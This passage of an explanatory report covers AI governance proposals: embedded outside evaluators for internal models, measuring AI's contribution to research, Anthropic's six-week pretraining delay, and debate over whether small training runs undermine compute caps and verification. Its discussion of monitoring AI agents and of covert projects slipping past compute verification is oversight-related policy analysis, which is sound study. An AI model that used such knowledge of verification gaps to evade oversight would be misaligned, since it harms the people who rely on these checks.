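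Outside evaluators embedded in each company would test the internal models, since these are the most likely to speed up AI research. According to 机器之心, OpenAI has now committed to embedded evaluators too. Kaplan links the measurements to Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would give evaluators time to examine a new internal model before the company used it for capabilities research.

Kaplan and the AI Futures Project both worry that pretraining measures miss gains from post-training. These measures address that problem, because a capability index rises with either kind of improvement. They would be harder to turn into a rule. Kaplan lists what companies should watch but sets no values at which they must stop. AI's contribution to research is especially hard to measure. METR spent months inside Anthropic and still could not say whether progress had sped up by 1.3 times or 3 times.

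The groups also differ on what to restrict. Larsen and Dean want to limit the compute used for capabilities R&D, whereas Kaplan focuses on the resulting models' capabilities. The two approaches could work together. Anthropic had already published a snapshot of how it allocates compute, along with measurements of AI-led research and of how well people oversee its agents.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and spend the time on alignment and on protecting its model weights. This delay is much milder than a cap, but Kaplan's third argument also applies to it if Anthropic spends those weeks on more reinforcement learning.

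Ben Lorica's commentary two days after the post supports the broader approach. Lorica plans to watch how much of model development AI does in 2027 and whether people get better at monitoring it. He thinks both deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

### Smaller training runs and compute limits

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, also disclosed that day that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This matters for the alternatives to a perplexity cap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that number to decide which models count as frontier models, and Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold ten times lower. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations.

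In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make algorithmic research public, assuming that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumes, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. 2001zhaozhao concluded that covert projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long.

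Nesov was less alarmed. McCandlish's statement covers most of the year's models, so the largest ones may have used more compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations. A training run of that size is hard to hide because it would occupy about 32,000 H100 chips for three months at 40% of their peak speed.

The disclosure weakens the case for Larsen and Dean's compute cap much less, because that cap limits a company's total compute for capabilities R&D, not the size of any one run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The cap would limit all of that work even at a company whose final training runs are small.
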